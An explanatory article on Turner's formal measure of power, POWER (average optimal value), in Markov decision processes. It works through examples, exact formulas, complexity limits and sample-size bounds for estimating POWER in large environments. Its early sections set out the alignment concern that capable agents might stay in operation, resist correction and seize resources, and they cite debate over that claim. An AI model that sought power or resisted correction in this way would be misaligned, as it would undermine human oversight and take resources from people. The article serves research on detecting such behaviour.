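# Estimating formal measures of power, such as average optimal value, in large environments

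## What does average optimal value measure?

Average optimal value measures how much power an agent has in a given situation, where "power" means the ability to achieve many different goals. To calculate it, a researcher specifies a large family of possible goals, works out how well the agent could do on each from that situation, and takes the average. The best-known version is POWER, capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019) first defined it for environments without chance. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended it to environments with chance and to a much wider range of goals.

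In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Alexander Turner supported this reading of power by pointing out that the French word "pouvoir" is both the verb "to be able to" and the noun "power". The definition also fits ordinary judgements fairly well. Money helps with most things a person might want, so it confers power, while physical restraint takes power away.

### Why alignment researchers wanted a number

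AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Many concerns in the field start from instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. For example, an agent can't fetch coffee or make paperclips once someone has switched it off, so staying in operation is useful for both goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the idea mainly to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and remarks that most of the proposed intermediate goals (staying in operation, resources, information) are forms of power. If that is right, a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal might resist correction and take resources from people.

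Not everyone accepted this. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that "thinking does not imply subjugating", and in 2019 the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell debated the matter in public. The disagreement was hard to settle because nobody had defined power precisely. Turner wanted a definition he could prove things about, and the 2021 paper proved that optimal behaviour tends to seek POWER in environments with certain symmetries.

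The work on power also had a more practical motive. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a training method called attainable utility preservation, which gives an agent a task and penalises it for changing its ability to pursue other goals. In the first experiments those other goals were random, but the method still made agents more careful. In one small test, the agent walked around a box instead of taking a shorter route that would have pushed the box irreversibly into a corner. Turner told AXRP that at the time it was unclear why the ability to pursue random goals should have anything to do with the damage people care about, and that the work on power began as an attempt to find out.

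The debate continues. Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may predict little, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the existing theorems do not show that agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Turner also said in the interview that the 2021 paper alone should not change anyone's estimate of real-world risk by much, since it assumes perfectly optimal agents that can observe everything.

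A measure of power is useful on either view. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) argues that we need one now to recognise when an AI system is amassing power and to notice when people are gradually losing theirs.

### A small environment

POWER applies to a Markov decision process (MDP), which models an environment as states, actions and the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state. Thorstad describes an eight-state example from the 2021 paper. From the start state, the agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Once it enters a room, it can never leave. Each room has an entrance state, a "low" state and a "high" state. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in low or high, or move freely between them. In the left-hand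 room, it can stay in low, but from high it must return to low on the next step. The environment is deterministic, so every probability is 0 or 1.

A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents one possible goal. Suppose a reward function gives 0.2 to the left room's low state and 0.9 to its high state, and the agent is now in low. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. From low, every policy makes the agent either stay there forever or alternate between low and high.

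Which is better depends on how much the future matters. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets this: a reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. A γ near 1 means a far-sighted agent. With γ = 0.5, the back-and-forth policy makes 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3, discounted visits to low, and 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, or 2/3, discounted visits to high. This list of discounted visits is the policy's visit distribution. Multiplying each entry by the reward of its state and adding up gives the value of the policy:

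0.2 × 4/3 + 0.9 × 2/3 ≈ 0.87

Staying put makes two discounted visits to low and is worth only 0.4. The optimal value of the state for this goal is therefore 0.87, the most that any policy can collect. If the goal changes so that low gives a reward of 0.7 and high gives 0.3, going back and forth is worth about 1.13 and staying is worth 1.4. The optimal value is then 1.4, and the best policy changes to staying put.

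### From optimal value to POWER

Average optimal value also depends on a reward distribution, a probability distribution over reward functions. In the simplest case, the rewards are IID (independent and identically distributed), meaning each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Average optimal value is the average of V(s, R, γ) over the reward distribution, where V(s, R, γ) is the optimal value of state s under reward function R. For just the two goals above, the average would be about 1.13, but the uniform distribution contains infinitely many goals, and average optimal value includes all of them.

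Turner saw two problems with using this average directly. First, it includes the reward of the agent's current state. The agent can't change where it already is, so that reward doesn't reflect its power. Second, the average grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because the entries of a visit distribution always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.5, 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A far-sighted agent would appear enormously powerful just because more terms in its sum carry significant weight.

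POWER corrects both:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V(s, R, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward and leaves the reward from the next step onward, weighted by γ, γ², γ³ and so on. These weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives a weighted average reward per future step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too, at every discount rate. The formula can't be evaluated directly at γ = 0 or γ = 1, so POWER is defined there by taking limits.

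As Turner points out, the corrections do not change which of two states ranks higher at a given γ when rewards are IID, because they subtract the same expected reward from every state and multiply the rest by the same factor. With other reward distributions, the corrections can change the ranking. Suppose one state always has a reward of 1 but leads only to a dead end with a random reward, while another always has a reward of 0 and leads to a choice between two such dead ends. At γ = 0.5, the first state has the higher average optimal value, 1.5 against 0.67, but the lower POWER, 0.5 against 0.67, because its advantage came entirely from its present reward, which POWER excludes.

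### Three states compared

Turner, Smith and colleagues compare the shutdown state, the low state on the left and the low state on the right in the eight-state environment, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| State | What the agent can do | POWER | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay for ever | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left, low | Stay, or visit a neighbour and come back | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
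| Right, low | Settle in either of two states | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The shutdown state is the easy case because the agent collects the same reward at every future step, whatever it does. That reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so its average is 1/2.

In the right-hand room the agent can settle wherever the reward is higher, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two random draws. Two random points cut the interval from 0 to 1 into three pieces, and the pieces have the same average length. The larger point therefore lies at 2/3 on average, and the smaller at 1/3. (With n points, the largest lies at n/(n + 1) on average.)

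The calculation for the left-hand room has two cases. For half of all goals, low has a larger reward than high, so the agent stays in low and collects the larger reward at every step, which is 2/3 on average. For the other half, high has the larger reward, but the agent cannot stay there, so it alternates between high and low, starting with high on the next step. In the weighted average, high has weight 1/(1 + γ) and low has weight γ/(1 + γ), which gives (2/3 + γ/3)/(1 + γ). The formula in the table is the mean of the two cases. At γ = 0.5, the cases are 0.667 and 0.556, and their mean is 0.611.

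The POWER of this state falls as γ rises. When γ is small, nearly all the weight is on the next step, where the agent can choose between two states, and little is on the forced return that follows. As γ approaches 1, the forced returns count almost as much as the visits, and POWER drops towards 7/12, or about 0.58.

Shutdown has a value of 1/2, even though a deactivated agent has no power in the ordinary sense, because an agent without choices still receives the average reward in expectation. This is the bottom of the scale. Turner showed in 2019 that, with IID rewards, no state has a value below the average reward. The highest value belongs to a state from which the agent can reach any state in one step and then stay in it. With eight states and uniform rewards, that value would be 8/9.

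### What the number depends on

A state's POWER depends on the discount rate γ and the reward distribution, and changing either can reverse which of two states has more. In an example from Turner, one state lets the agent choose immediately between two states where it will stay forever, while another makes it wait a step and then choose among three. Under uniform IID rewards, the first has POWER 2/3. The second has (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4, because the forced step gives an average reward of 1/2 and the best of the three final states gives 3/4 on average. The second state has more POWER when γ exceeds 2/3. If each reward is the square of a uniform draw, which makes high rewards rarer, the threshold falls to 0.625.

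The measure also depends on which states are listed as separate. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. Thorstad uses the case against the theorems, but it also bears on the measure. With 99 such states, uniform IID rewards and the option of staying put, an agent in Dreamland has POWER 0.99, far more than in either room, though few people would call that power. The score is high because every sheep-counting state is treated as something separate that an agent might want. If the reward distribution always gave those states the same reward as each other, the agent's POWER in Dreamland would return to 1/2.

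POWER measures what an agent could do, and it does not directly predict where agents will go. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of a person with a device that can teleport them to any place on Earth except one. They could spend a moment upgrading the device to reach that last place. The upgrade adds a little power, but for nearly every destination the best plan is to skip it and leave at once.

Empowerment, another well-known measure of an agent's control, does not involve goals. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about its later states, or, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, the capacity of the channel from actions to future states.

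The three-state comparison was simple enough to work out by hand because each goal only required comparing two numbers. Most environments have no such shortcut. In the definition of POWER, V(s, R, γ) is the result of a search for the best policy under one reward function, and the average requires such a result for every possible goal.

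## Why does the POWER of one state require solving many planning problems?

Solving a planning problem means finding the optimal value of a state for one reward function. Computing the POWER of a state requires solving many of these problems because the maximum over policies must be found separately for each reward function before averaging over reward functions.

The low state in the right-hand room shows why the order matters. The agent can settle in low or in high, and with uniform IID rewards each has an average reward of 1/2. If the agent had to choose before learning its goal, it would average 1/2 per step. Because it knows its goal, it picks the better state and averages 2/3 per step.

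### Averaging the rewards first

If rewards are IID, averaging all the reward functions into one and solving only that planning problem gives every state the same score, so it can't replace solving them separately. Every state has the same mean reward, and the entries of every visit distribution add up to 1/(1 − γ), so every policy has the same value under the averaged reward. With uniform rewards, every state, including shutdown and Dreamland, would score 1/2 after POWER's two corrections.

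The shortcut does give a valid lower bound. For a fixed policy, value is a weighted sum of rewards, which makes it a linear function of the reward function. Optimal value is the largest of these linear functions, so its graph bends upwards wherever one policy takes over from another. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, rely on the same property, which mathematicians call convexity. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average:

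average over R of V(s, R, γ) ≥ V(s, average R, γ)

The two sides are equal when a single policy is optimal for every goal, as at shutdown, where all policies do the same thing. The bound can also be close when nearly every goal gives a high reward to the same state and almost nothing elsewhere, because one policy then suits nearly all of them. With IID rewards, however, the bound reduces to the already known fact that no state's POWER is below the average reward.

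Turner also proved an upper bound that can be computed without planning. It assumes that at each future step t, the agent can occupy the best of all the states reachable in exactly t steps, whatever it did before. With uniform IID rewards and n such states, the agent would collect n/(n + 1) on average at that step. The bound is the sum of these averages, weighted by (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ², .... For the low state on the left, two states are reachable at every step, so the bound is 2/3, while the true POWER at γ = 0.5 is 0.61. The bound is too high because it ignores the forced return from high to low. It is even less helpful on a large open grid, where a far-sighted agent can eventually reach almost every cell, so every starting point gets a bound close to 1.

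### An exact formula

Turner gives an exact formula that replaces infinitely many planning problems with a finite number of regions. Although there are infinitely many reward functions, a finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so many goals must share an optimal policy. The formula groups goals accordingly:

average optimal value of s = sum over undominated f of the integral, over the region of f, of (f · r) dF(r)

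Here f is a visit distribution and r is a reward function written as a list with one number per state. The product f · r multiplies each state's visits by its reward and adds up the results, which gives the value of the corresponding policy. The region of f contains the reward functions for which f is optimal, and dF(r) weights them by their probability. A visit distribution is undominated if it is the only optimal one for at least one reward function and discount rate. In the right-hand room, going back and forth between low and high is dominated, because the agent never does worse by settling in whichever of the two has the higher reward.

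The low state in the left-hand room has two undominated visit distributions. At γ = 0.5, staying put gives two discounted visits to low and none to high, while alternating gives 4/3 to low and 2/3 to high. The two distributions have equal value when low and high have the same reward, so the boundary between their regions lies there. On a square with low's reward along one side and high's along the other, this boundary is the diagonal, and each region is a triangle containing half of all goals.

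In the triangle where low has the higher reward, that reward averages 2/3 and the agent stays put, which is worth 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 on average. In the other triangle, low averages 1/3 and high averages 2/3, so alternating is worth 4/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/9. Each triangle contributes half its value, so the average optimal value is 2/3 + 4/9 = 10/9, or about 1.11. Subtracting the current state's average reward of 1/2 and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ, which is 1 here, gives the familiar POWER of 0.61.

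This calculation needed only two dimensions because the rewards of only two states mattered. With 220 relevant states, the regions have 220 dimensions. Their sides are still flat because each comparison between two visit distributions is a linear inequality, but Turner warns that finding the regions and integrating over them may be difficult. The boundaries can also move when γ changes, and the calculation must then be redone for each discount rate. Turner proved that in deterministic environments where no optimal policy changes with γ, POWER is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, such as the expression for the left-hand room, (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

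### POWER as the spread of a shape

The formula also has a geometric reading. Moving POWER's corrections inside the maximum gives

POWER(s, γ) = average over R of the maximum, over g in K(s), of g · r

where g = (1 − γ)/γ × (f − e), and e is a list with 1 for the current state and 0 for all others. Each g gives the share of the agent's discounted future that it spends in each state, so its entries add up to 1. K(s) is the set of all such lists available from s, and each list is a point in space.

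The support function of a set K gives the largest value of g · r over all points g in K, which measures how far K extends in the direction r. POWER is therefore the average of the support function of K(s) over directions r drawn from the reward distribution. A state has more POWER when K(s) spreads more widely.

In the three-state comparison, the spread is easy to calculate. At shutdown, K is a single point. For the low state on the right, it runs from the point (1, 0), meaning all of the future in low, to (0, 1), meaning all of it in high. For the low state on the left at γ = 0.5, it runs only from (1, 0) to (1/3, 2/3), which is two thirds as far. The larger of two numbers is their mean plus half the distance between them. Two independent uniform rewards differ by 1/3 on average, so if c is the length of the segment as a fraction of the one on the right,

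POWER = 1/2 + c/6

This gives 0.50 for shutdown, 0.61 for the left and 0.67 for the right, matching the earlier values.

A dominated policy adds nothing to POWER because its point lies between those of other policies. For example, alternating in the right-hand room gives (1/3, 2/3), which is already on the segment. Policies that choose randomly between actions also add only points between the corners, so including them leaves POWER unchanged.

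*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) describes the filled-in shape with one linear equation per state. In each equation, the discounted visits to a state equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the visits that flow in. Planning for one goal then becomes a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints. A few equations can describe a shape with an enormous number of corners. Finding the farthest corner in one direction is relatively easy, but the exact average depends on every corner that is farthest in some direction.

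### How many regions there can be

An environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |A|^|S| deterministic policies. A grid with 220 cells and five actions has 5²²⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁵³. Many of these policies differ only in cells the agent never visits, and others are dominated, so the number of regions can be far smaller.

The number of regions in the exact formula can grow exponentially with the number of states. Suppose an agent leaves a starting state, passes through 20 stages, chooses freely between two states at each stage, and ends in a final state that it can't leave. The environment has only 42 states but 2²⁰ paths, slightly more than a million. Each path is the only optimal one for the goal that gives a reward of 1 to the states on it and 0 to all others, so the formula has a separate region for each path.

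Results from neighbouring fields should be applied carefully here because "nondominated" has more than one meaning. *Multi-objective dynamic programming with limited precision* (2020) describes deterministic environments with 2ᵈ policies, where d is the depth, and exponentially many nondominated values. Each value is a pair of numbers, one per objective, and is nondominated if no other pair is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. In one of the paper's examples, all the pairs lie on a straight line, so any fixed weighting of the two objectives either makes one end of the line best or ties all the pairs. Only the two end values would therefore have regions of their own in Turner's formula.

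Regan and Boutilier use a notion much closer to Turner's, calling a policy nondominated if it is optimal for some possible reward function. They wanted to find policies that perform acceptably when the reward function is uncertain, but they had to list the same kind of regions. In their experiments, they generated random environments with 64 states and varied the number of independent quantities that determined the rewards. Each row of the table shows averages over 20 environments.

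| Reward dimensions | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered much less than the number of reward dimensions. With a reward function built from two features, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of nondominated policies only from about 3 to 11. POWER with IID rewards is a hard case because it has as many reward dimensions as states. The run times come from 2010 hardware, but the growth in the number of policies doesn't depend on hardware.

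Listing the regions also involves planning. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm starts with the optimal policy for an arbitrary reward function. It then considers changing one action in one state and searches for a reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy found so far. If one exists, the algorithm solves the planning problem for that reward function, adds the optimal policy to the list and repeats the search, so it solves one planning problem for every nondominated policy. Oh and Kim's faster method finds the walls of a region and crosses each one into the next region. Its running time is proportional to the number of regions, which made it orders of magnitude faster in their tests, but a million regions would still take at least a million steps.

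An incomplete list of policies may be enough. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, repeatedly added the policy that most reduced the largest error over all possible reward functions. In a test on small environments, 500 policies brought that error below 1% of its starting value, and 2,000 brought it to nearly 0.1%. An incomplete list would give a lower bound on average optimal value, because leaving out policies cannot raise the maximum, and the average error could not exceed the largest error. But the test used rewards with few dimensions, so it doesn't show that 500 policies would suffice for IID rewards on a large grid.

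### When exact calculation is easy

Having many regions does not always make POWER hard to calculate. Turner gives three shortcuts for environments with the right structure.

The simplest covers forced delay. If the agent has no choice for ℓ steps and then arrives at state s′, IID rewards give

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ^ℓ) × average reward + γ^ℓ × POWER(s′, γ)

Suppose a corridor takes three forced steps to reach the low state in the right-hand room, which has POWER 2/3. At γ = 0.9, γ³ is 0.729, so the start of the corridor has POWER 0.271 × 1/2 + 0.729 × 2/3, or about 0.62. At γ = 0.5, its POWER is only 0.52, because the agent gives little weight to rewards beyond the corridor.

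Another shortcut applies to time-uniform states. A state is time-uniform if, at each future step, either all the states the agent could be in have the same set of possible next states, or each of them leads only to itself. The agent can then move to the best available state at every step without giving up anything later, so the upper bound based on reachable states is exact.

The 20-stage environment meets this condition, so its POWER can be calculated without integrating over a million regions. The agent collects the better of two rewards at each of 20 steps, averaging 2/3, and then a single reward forever, averaging 1/2. Its POWER is (1 − γ²⁰) × 2/3 + γ²⁰ × 1/2, which is about 0.65 at γ = 0.9.

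Turner's factored theorem applies when the undominated visit distributions fall into groups and the rewards in different groups are independent. The best values in the groups are then independent random variables, so the probability that all of them are below v is the product of the probabilities for each group. This product, as a function of v, determines the average of the largest value.

In Turner's example, the agent chooses among three final states. Two have rewards that are uniform between 0 and 1, so each reward is below v with probability v. The third reward tends to be higher and is below v with probability v². All three are below v with probability v × v × v² = v⁴. The largest reward therefore has density 4v³, and its average is the integral of v × 4v³ from 0 to 1, which is 4/5. If all three rewards were uniform, the average would be 3/4.

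This works well in tree-like environments, where branches never rejoin. When options share states, the theorem does not apply. For example, from low on the left, staying and alternating both collect low's reward. Treating their values as independent at γ = 0.5 would give a POWER of 0.65 instead of the correct 0.61.

For small deterministic environments, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* links to code that calculates POWER under uniform IID rewards. Turner conjectured that POWER can be computed efficiently in general but did not prove it. Sampling avoids the regions by solving planning problems for a limited number of randomly drawn goals, so the compute it needs depends first on how much each planning problem takes.

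### The cost of one planning problem

Value iteration is a standard way to solve an MDP. It starts by setting every state's value to 0 and then updates all of them repeatedly:

new V(s) = R(s) + γ × the largest average of V at the next state, over all actions

A sweep is one pass through all the states. The earlier goal gave 0.2 to low and 0.9 to high in the left-hand room. For that goal, with γ = 0.5, the value of low after successive sweeps is 0.20, 0.65, 0.70, 0.81 and 0.83, approaching the optimal value of 0.87.

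After k sweeps, value iteration has computed the most reward the agent could collect in k steps. Later rewards carry a fraction γᵏ of the total weight, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the result is too low by at most γᵏ on POWER's scale of reward per step. Keeping the error within 0.01 takes about 460 sweeps at γ = 0.99 (ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458), 44 at γ = 0.9, and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999.

On a 220-cell grid with five actions, a size that researchers have used in experiments, each sweep evaluates 1,100 state-action pairs. With 460 sweeps, one goal takes about 506,000 updates. A thousand goals would take about half a billion, which is manageable on an ordinary computer. Solving for each goal gives the optimal value of every cell, so the same thousand solutions can be used to estimate POWER for all 220 cells.

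Each update on this grid takes little computation because each action leads to one particular cell. If every action could lead anywhere, an update would have to average over 220 possible next states, and planning for one goal would take about 111 million multiplications. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 1995) gives the general running time of a sweep as proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. A sweep is faster when most transitions have probability zero, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996).

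Finding an exactly optimal policy can take much longer. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) constructs examples in which the number of sweeps grows exponentially with the number of actions, because value iteration takes very long to separate two nearly equal options. This hardly matters for POWER, since picking the slightly worse option barely changes the value. Feinberg and He (2020) proved in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* that, for a given discount rate, size of rewards and accuracy, the number of operations needed to find a nearly optimal policy is at most a polynomial in the number of state-action pairs.

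### When states are combinations of features

The number of states can itself be enormous. Researchers often describe an environment by its features, such as whether a door is open or whether a robot is carrying a box. Each combination of feature values is a separate state, so every additional yes/no feature doubles the number of states. Eight such features give 256 states, more than the 220-cell grid has, and 50 give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

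Storing an eight-byte value for each of these states would take about 9 petabytes. With five actions, 460 sweeps would need about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ updates, which would take 82 years for a single goal at a billion updates per second. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can still be impractical here, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features.

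In some environments, a cleverer algorithm could work directly from the features and avoid listing the states. No method is efficient for all environments, because a short description can specify a very long computation. Suppose 50 features represent 50 bits of a computer's memory, and each step of the environment runs one step of a program. Only states in which the program has finished and output "yes" give a reward. The start state then has a positive optimal value if and only if the program eventually outputs "yes", and finding that out might take around 10¹⁵ steps.

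Deciding whether an agent can reach a goal with a given probability is EXPTIME-complete when the problem includes both choices and chance and has no time limit. It is therefore as hard as any problem that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description, and the proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture.

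Discounting limits how far ahead a planner must look. At γ = 0.99, POWER barely depends on anything after the first 460 steps, so a planner could search forward from one state without listing all the others. But with five actions available at each step, there are more than 10³²⁰ possible sequences of that length, so trying them all is also infeasible. A practical planner has to exploit some regularity in the environment.

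A recent advance in linear programming does not change this. For decades, the known polynomial-time algorithms were only "weakly polynomial", meaning that the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, which does not have that dependence (Kalai, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, 2026). An MDP with a known reward function can be written as a linear program, so the result covers planning at any discount rate below 1. Ye had proved a similar result for MDPs in 2011, but only for a fixed discount rate.

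The linear program for 50 features still has about 10¹⁵ equations, one for each state, and the new algorithm would have to read all of them. It would also still have to solve a thousand linear programs for a thousand reward functions, because each reward function keeps the same constraints but changes the quantity to maximise.

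## How many sampled reward functions are enough?

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, about 18,400 randomly drawn reward functions are enough to estimate the POWER of one state to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. This number is the same for every environment, regardless of size. Comparing two neighbouring states can take only about 30 draws if both states are evaluated on the same reward functions, but hundreds of thousands if each state is evaluated on separate ones.

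### The standard estimator

The estimator has four steps:

1. Draw n reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ, independently from the reward distribution.
2. Solve the planning problem for each one, which gives its optimal value V(s, Rᵢ, γ).
3. Apply POWER's two corrections to each result: Xᵢ = (1 − γ)/γ × [V(s, Rᵢ, γ) − Rᵢ(s)].
4. Average X₁ to Xₙ.

This is a Monte Carlo estimate. Each Xᵢ equals POWER on average, so the estimate isn't systematically too high or too low, as long as step 2 finds the true optimal values.

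The two goals from the left-hand room are a very small sample. At γ = 0.5, the goal that gives 0.2 to low and 0.9 to high has an optimal value of 0.867 at low, so X₁ = 0.667. The goal that gives 0.7 to low and 0.3 to high has an optimal value of 1.4, so X₂ = 0.7. The estimate is 0.683, while the true POWER is 0.611. The difference is sampling error, which comes from averaging over a finite number of reward functions.

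### A limit on the sampling error

Each Xᵢ is a weighted average of future rewards. If all rewards lie between b and c, every Xᵢ does too. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sum of such values is likely to stray from its expectation. In the form given by Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, it covers n independent random variables, each confined to an interval of width wᵢ. If S is their sum, then

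P(|S − expected S| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²))

Here every width is c − b, so the denominator is n(c − b)². An error of ε in the average is an error of nε in the sum, so t² is n²ε². One factor of n cancels, leaving Turner's sampling bound for POWER:

P(|estimate − POWER| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε² / (c − b)²)

To keep the probability of failure below δ, it is enough to choose

n ≥ (c − b)² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

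With rewards between 0 and 1, 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and an error of ε = 0.01, the required number of reward functions is 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400. This number is proportional to 1/ε², so an error of 0.1 needs only 185 reward functions, but an error of 0.001 needs 1.8 million. Raising the confidence has a much smaller effect. At an error of 0.01, going from 95% to 99% increases the number from 18,400 to about 26,500.

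The bound applies only when rewards have known limits. If they ranged from −10 to 10, the same absolute error would take 400 times as many draws. Turner gives a similar bound for optimality probability, the share of goals for which a particular choice is optimal. That bound applies even when rewards have no limits, because each goal counts as either 0 or 1.

Far fewer draws are often enough, because Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, in which the values are concentrated at the two ends of the interval. For the low state in the right-hand room, each Xᵢ is the larger of two uniform draws and has a standard deviation of 0.24. The normal approximation then gives about 2,100 reward functions for an error of 0.01. In a 99-state Dreamland, where the agent can always settle in the best state, an estimate from a single reward function is within 0.01 of the true POWER about 86% of the time.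 A researcher can therefore start with a modest sample, measure how much the values vary, and draw more if necessary.

### Estimating every state at once

Mapping POWER requires an estimate for every state. The same sampled reward functions can be used for all states, because solving the environment for one reward function gives the optimal value of every state.

The estimates have more chances to go wrong, however. The probability that at least one of them misses by ε or more is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. This is the union bound, and it holds even though the estimates share rewards and their errors are related. With |S| states and rewards between 0 and 1, the requirement becomes

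n ≥ ln(2|S|/δ) / (2ε²)

The number of states appears only inside a logarithm, so it has little effect:

| States that must all be within 0.01 | Reward functions needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18,400 |
| 220 | 45,400 |
| 1 million | 87,500 |
| 2⁵⁰ (50 yes/no features) | 192,000 |

Planning time grows much faster. Going from a 220-cell grid to a million-cell grid roughly doubles the number of goals but makes each sweep of value iteration take about 4,500 times as long. At γ = 0.99, with five actions, 460 sweeps per goal and a billion updates per second, the smaller grid would take about 23 seconds and the larger one more than two days.

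### What "efficiently" means here

Turner concludes that POWER can be approximated efficiently, with high probability, at any fixed discount rate below 1. This is because the number of samples needed does not grow with the size of the environment, and value iteration solves each planning problem in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

"Efficiently" therefore applies only when a computer can feasibly list the states. With 50 yes/no features, one planning problem takes about 82 years, so solving 18,400 of them one after another would take about 1.5 million years. This makes step 2 of the estimator infeasible, even though the sample size is still manageable.

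Fixing the discount rate also matters, because the number of sweeps grows without limit as γ approaches 1. A discount rate of 0.999999 takes only a few digits to write, but keeping the planning error within 0.01 takes about 4.6 million sweeps. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* addresses this for policy iteration, another planning algorithm. If γ is part of the input, the paper's polynomial guarantee holds only if γ's denominator is written in unary, which takes a million marks for 0.999999. If γ is written in decimal, the same bound on running time can be exponential in the length of the input.

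Sampling can't settle Turner's conjecture about computing POWER exactly, because each additional decimal place of accuracy requires 100 times as many sampled reward functions. Reducing the error to 10⁻¹⁰ would require about 2 × 10²⁰ samples.

### Why neighbouring states are harder to rank

An estimation error of 0.01 can be larger than every difference in POWER a researcher wants to detect. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between b and c, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.001 at γ = 0.999.

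The reason is that an agent in the worse state can simply move to the better one. Call the better state s and the worse one s′. On its first step from s′, the agent moves to s and collects a reward of at least b, which has weight 1 − γ in the average. After that it can do whatever it would have done from s, with weight γ. So

POWER(s′, γ) ≥ (1 − γ)b + γ × POWER(s, γ)

Rearranging gives

POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ) ≤ (1 − γ)(POWER(s, γ) − b)

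POWER can't exceed the largest reward, c, so the right-hand side is at most (1 − γ)(c − b). A far-sighted agent (γ close to 1) therefore loses very little by starting one step away from a better position.

Now suppose two neighbouring cells differ by 0.005 at γ = 0.99, half the largest possible gap, and a researcher estimates each from its own independent sample. To be sure of the order, it is enough to keep each error below 0.0025. Allowing each estimate a 2.5% chance of failure gives

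n = ln(2/0.025) / (2 × 0.0025²) ≈ 350,000 reward functions per state

This calculation somewhat overestimates the number of samples needed. *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) addresses a similar problem, choosing the best action from simulated trials. It bounds the chance of an incorrect choice between two actions by 2 exp(−nΔ²/2), where Δ is the gap between their averages. With Δ = 0.005, that gives about 295,000 samples. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two averages lowers the figure to 148,000, which is still eight times the number needed for one state with an error of 0.01.

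Irreversible choices are often easier to compare because they can create much larger gaps in POWER. For example, the shutdown state has POWER 1/2 and the low state on the right has 2/3. Even by the worst-case bound, about 130 independent draws per state are enough to establish which is higher.

### Using the same rewards for both states

The researcher needs far fewer draws if they use the same reward functions for both neighbouring states. For each reward function, they calculate Xᵢ at both states and subtract one from the other, then average the differences.

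The limit on neighbouring states holds for any bounded reward distribution, including one that always returns the same reward function. It therefore applies to every sampled goal separately. At γ = 0.99, each paired difference must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, an interval of width 0.02. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

n = 0.02² × ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.005²) ≈ 30

Some of the drop from 350,000 comes from the cruder calculation for independent samples. The like-for-like comparison is 148,000 against 30, a factor of about 5,000.

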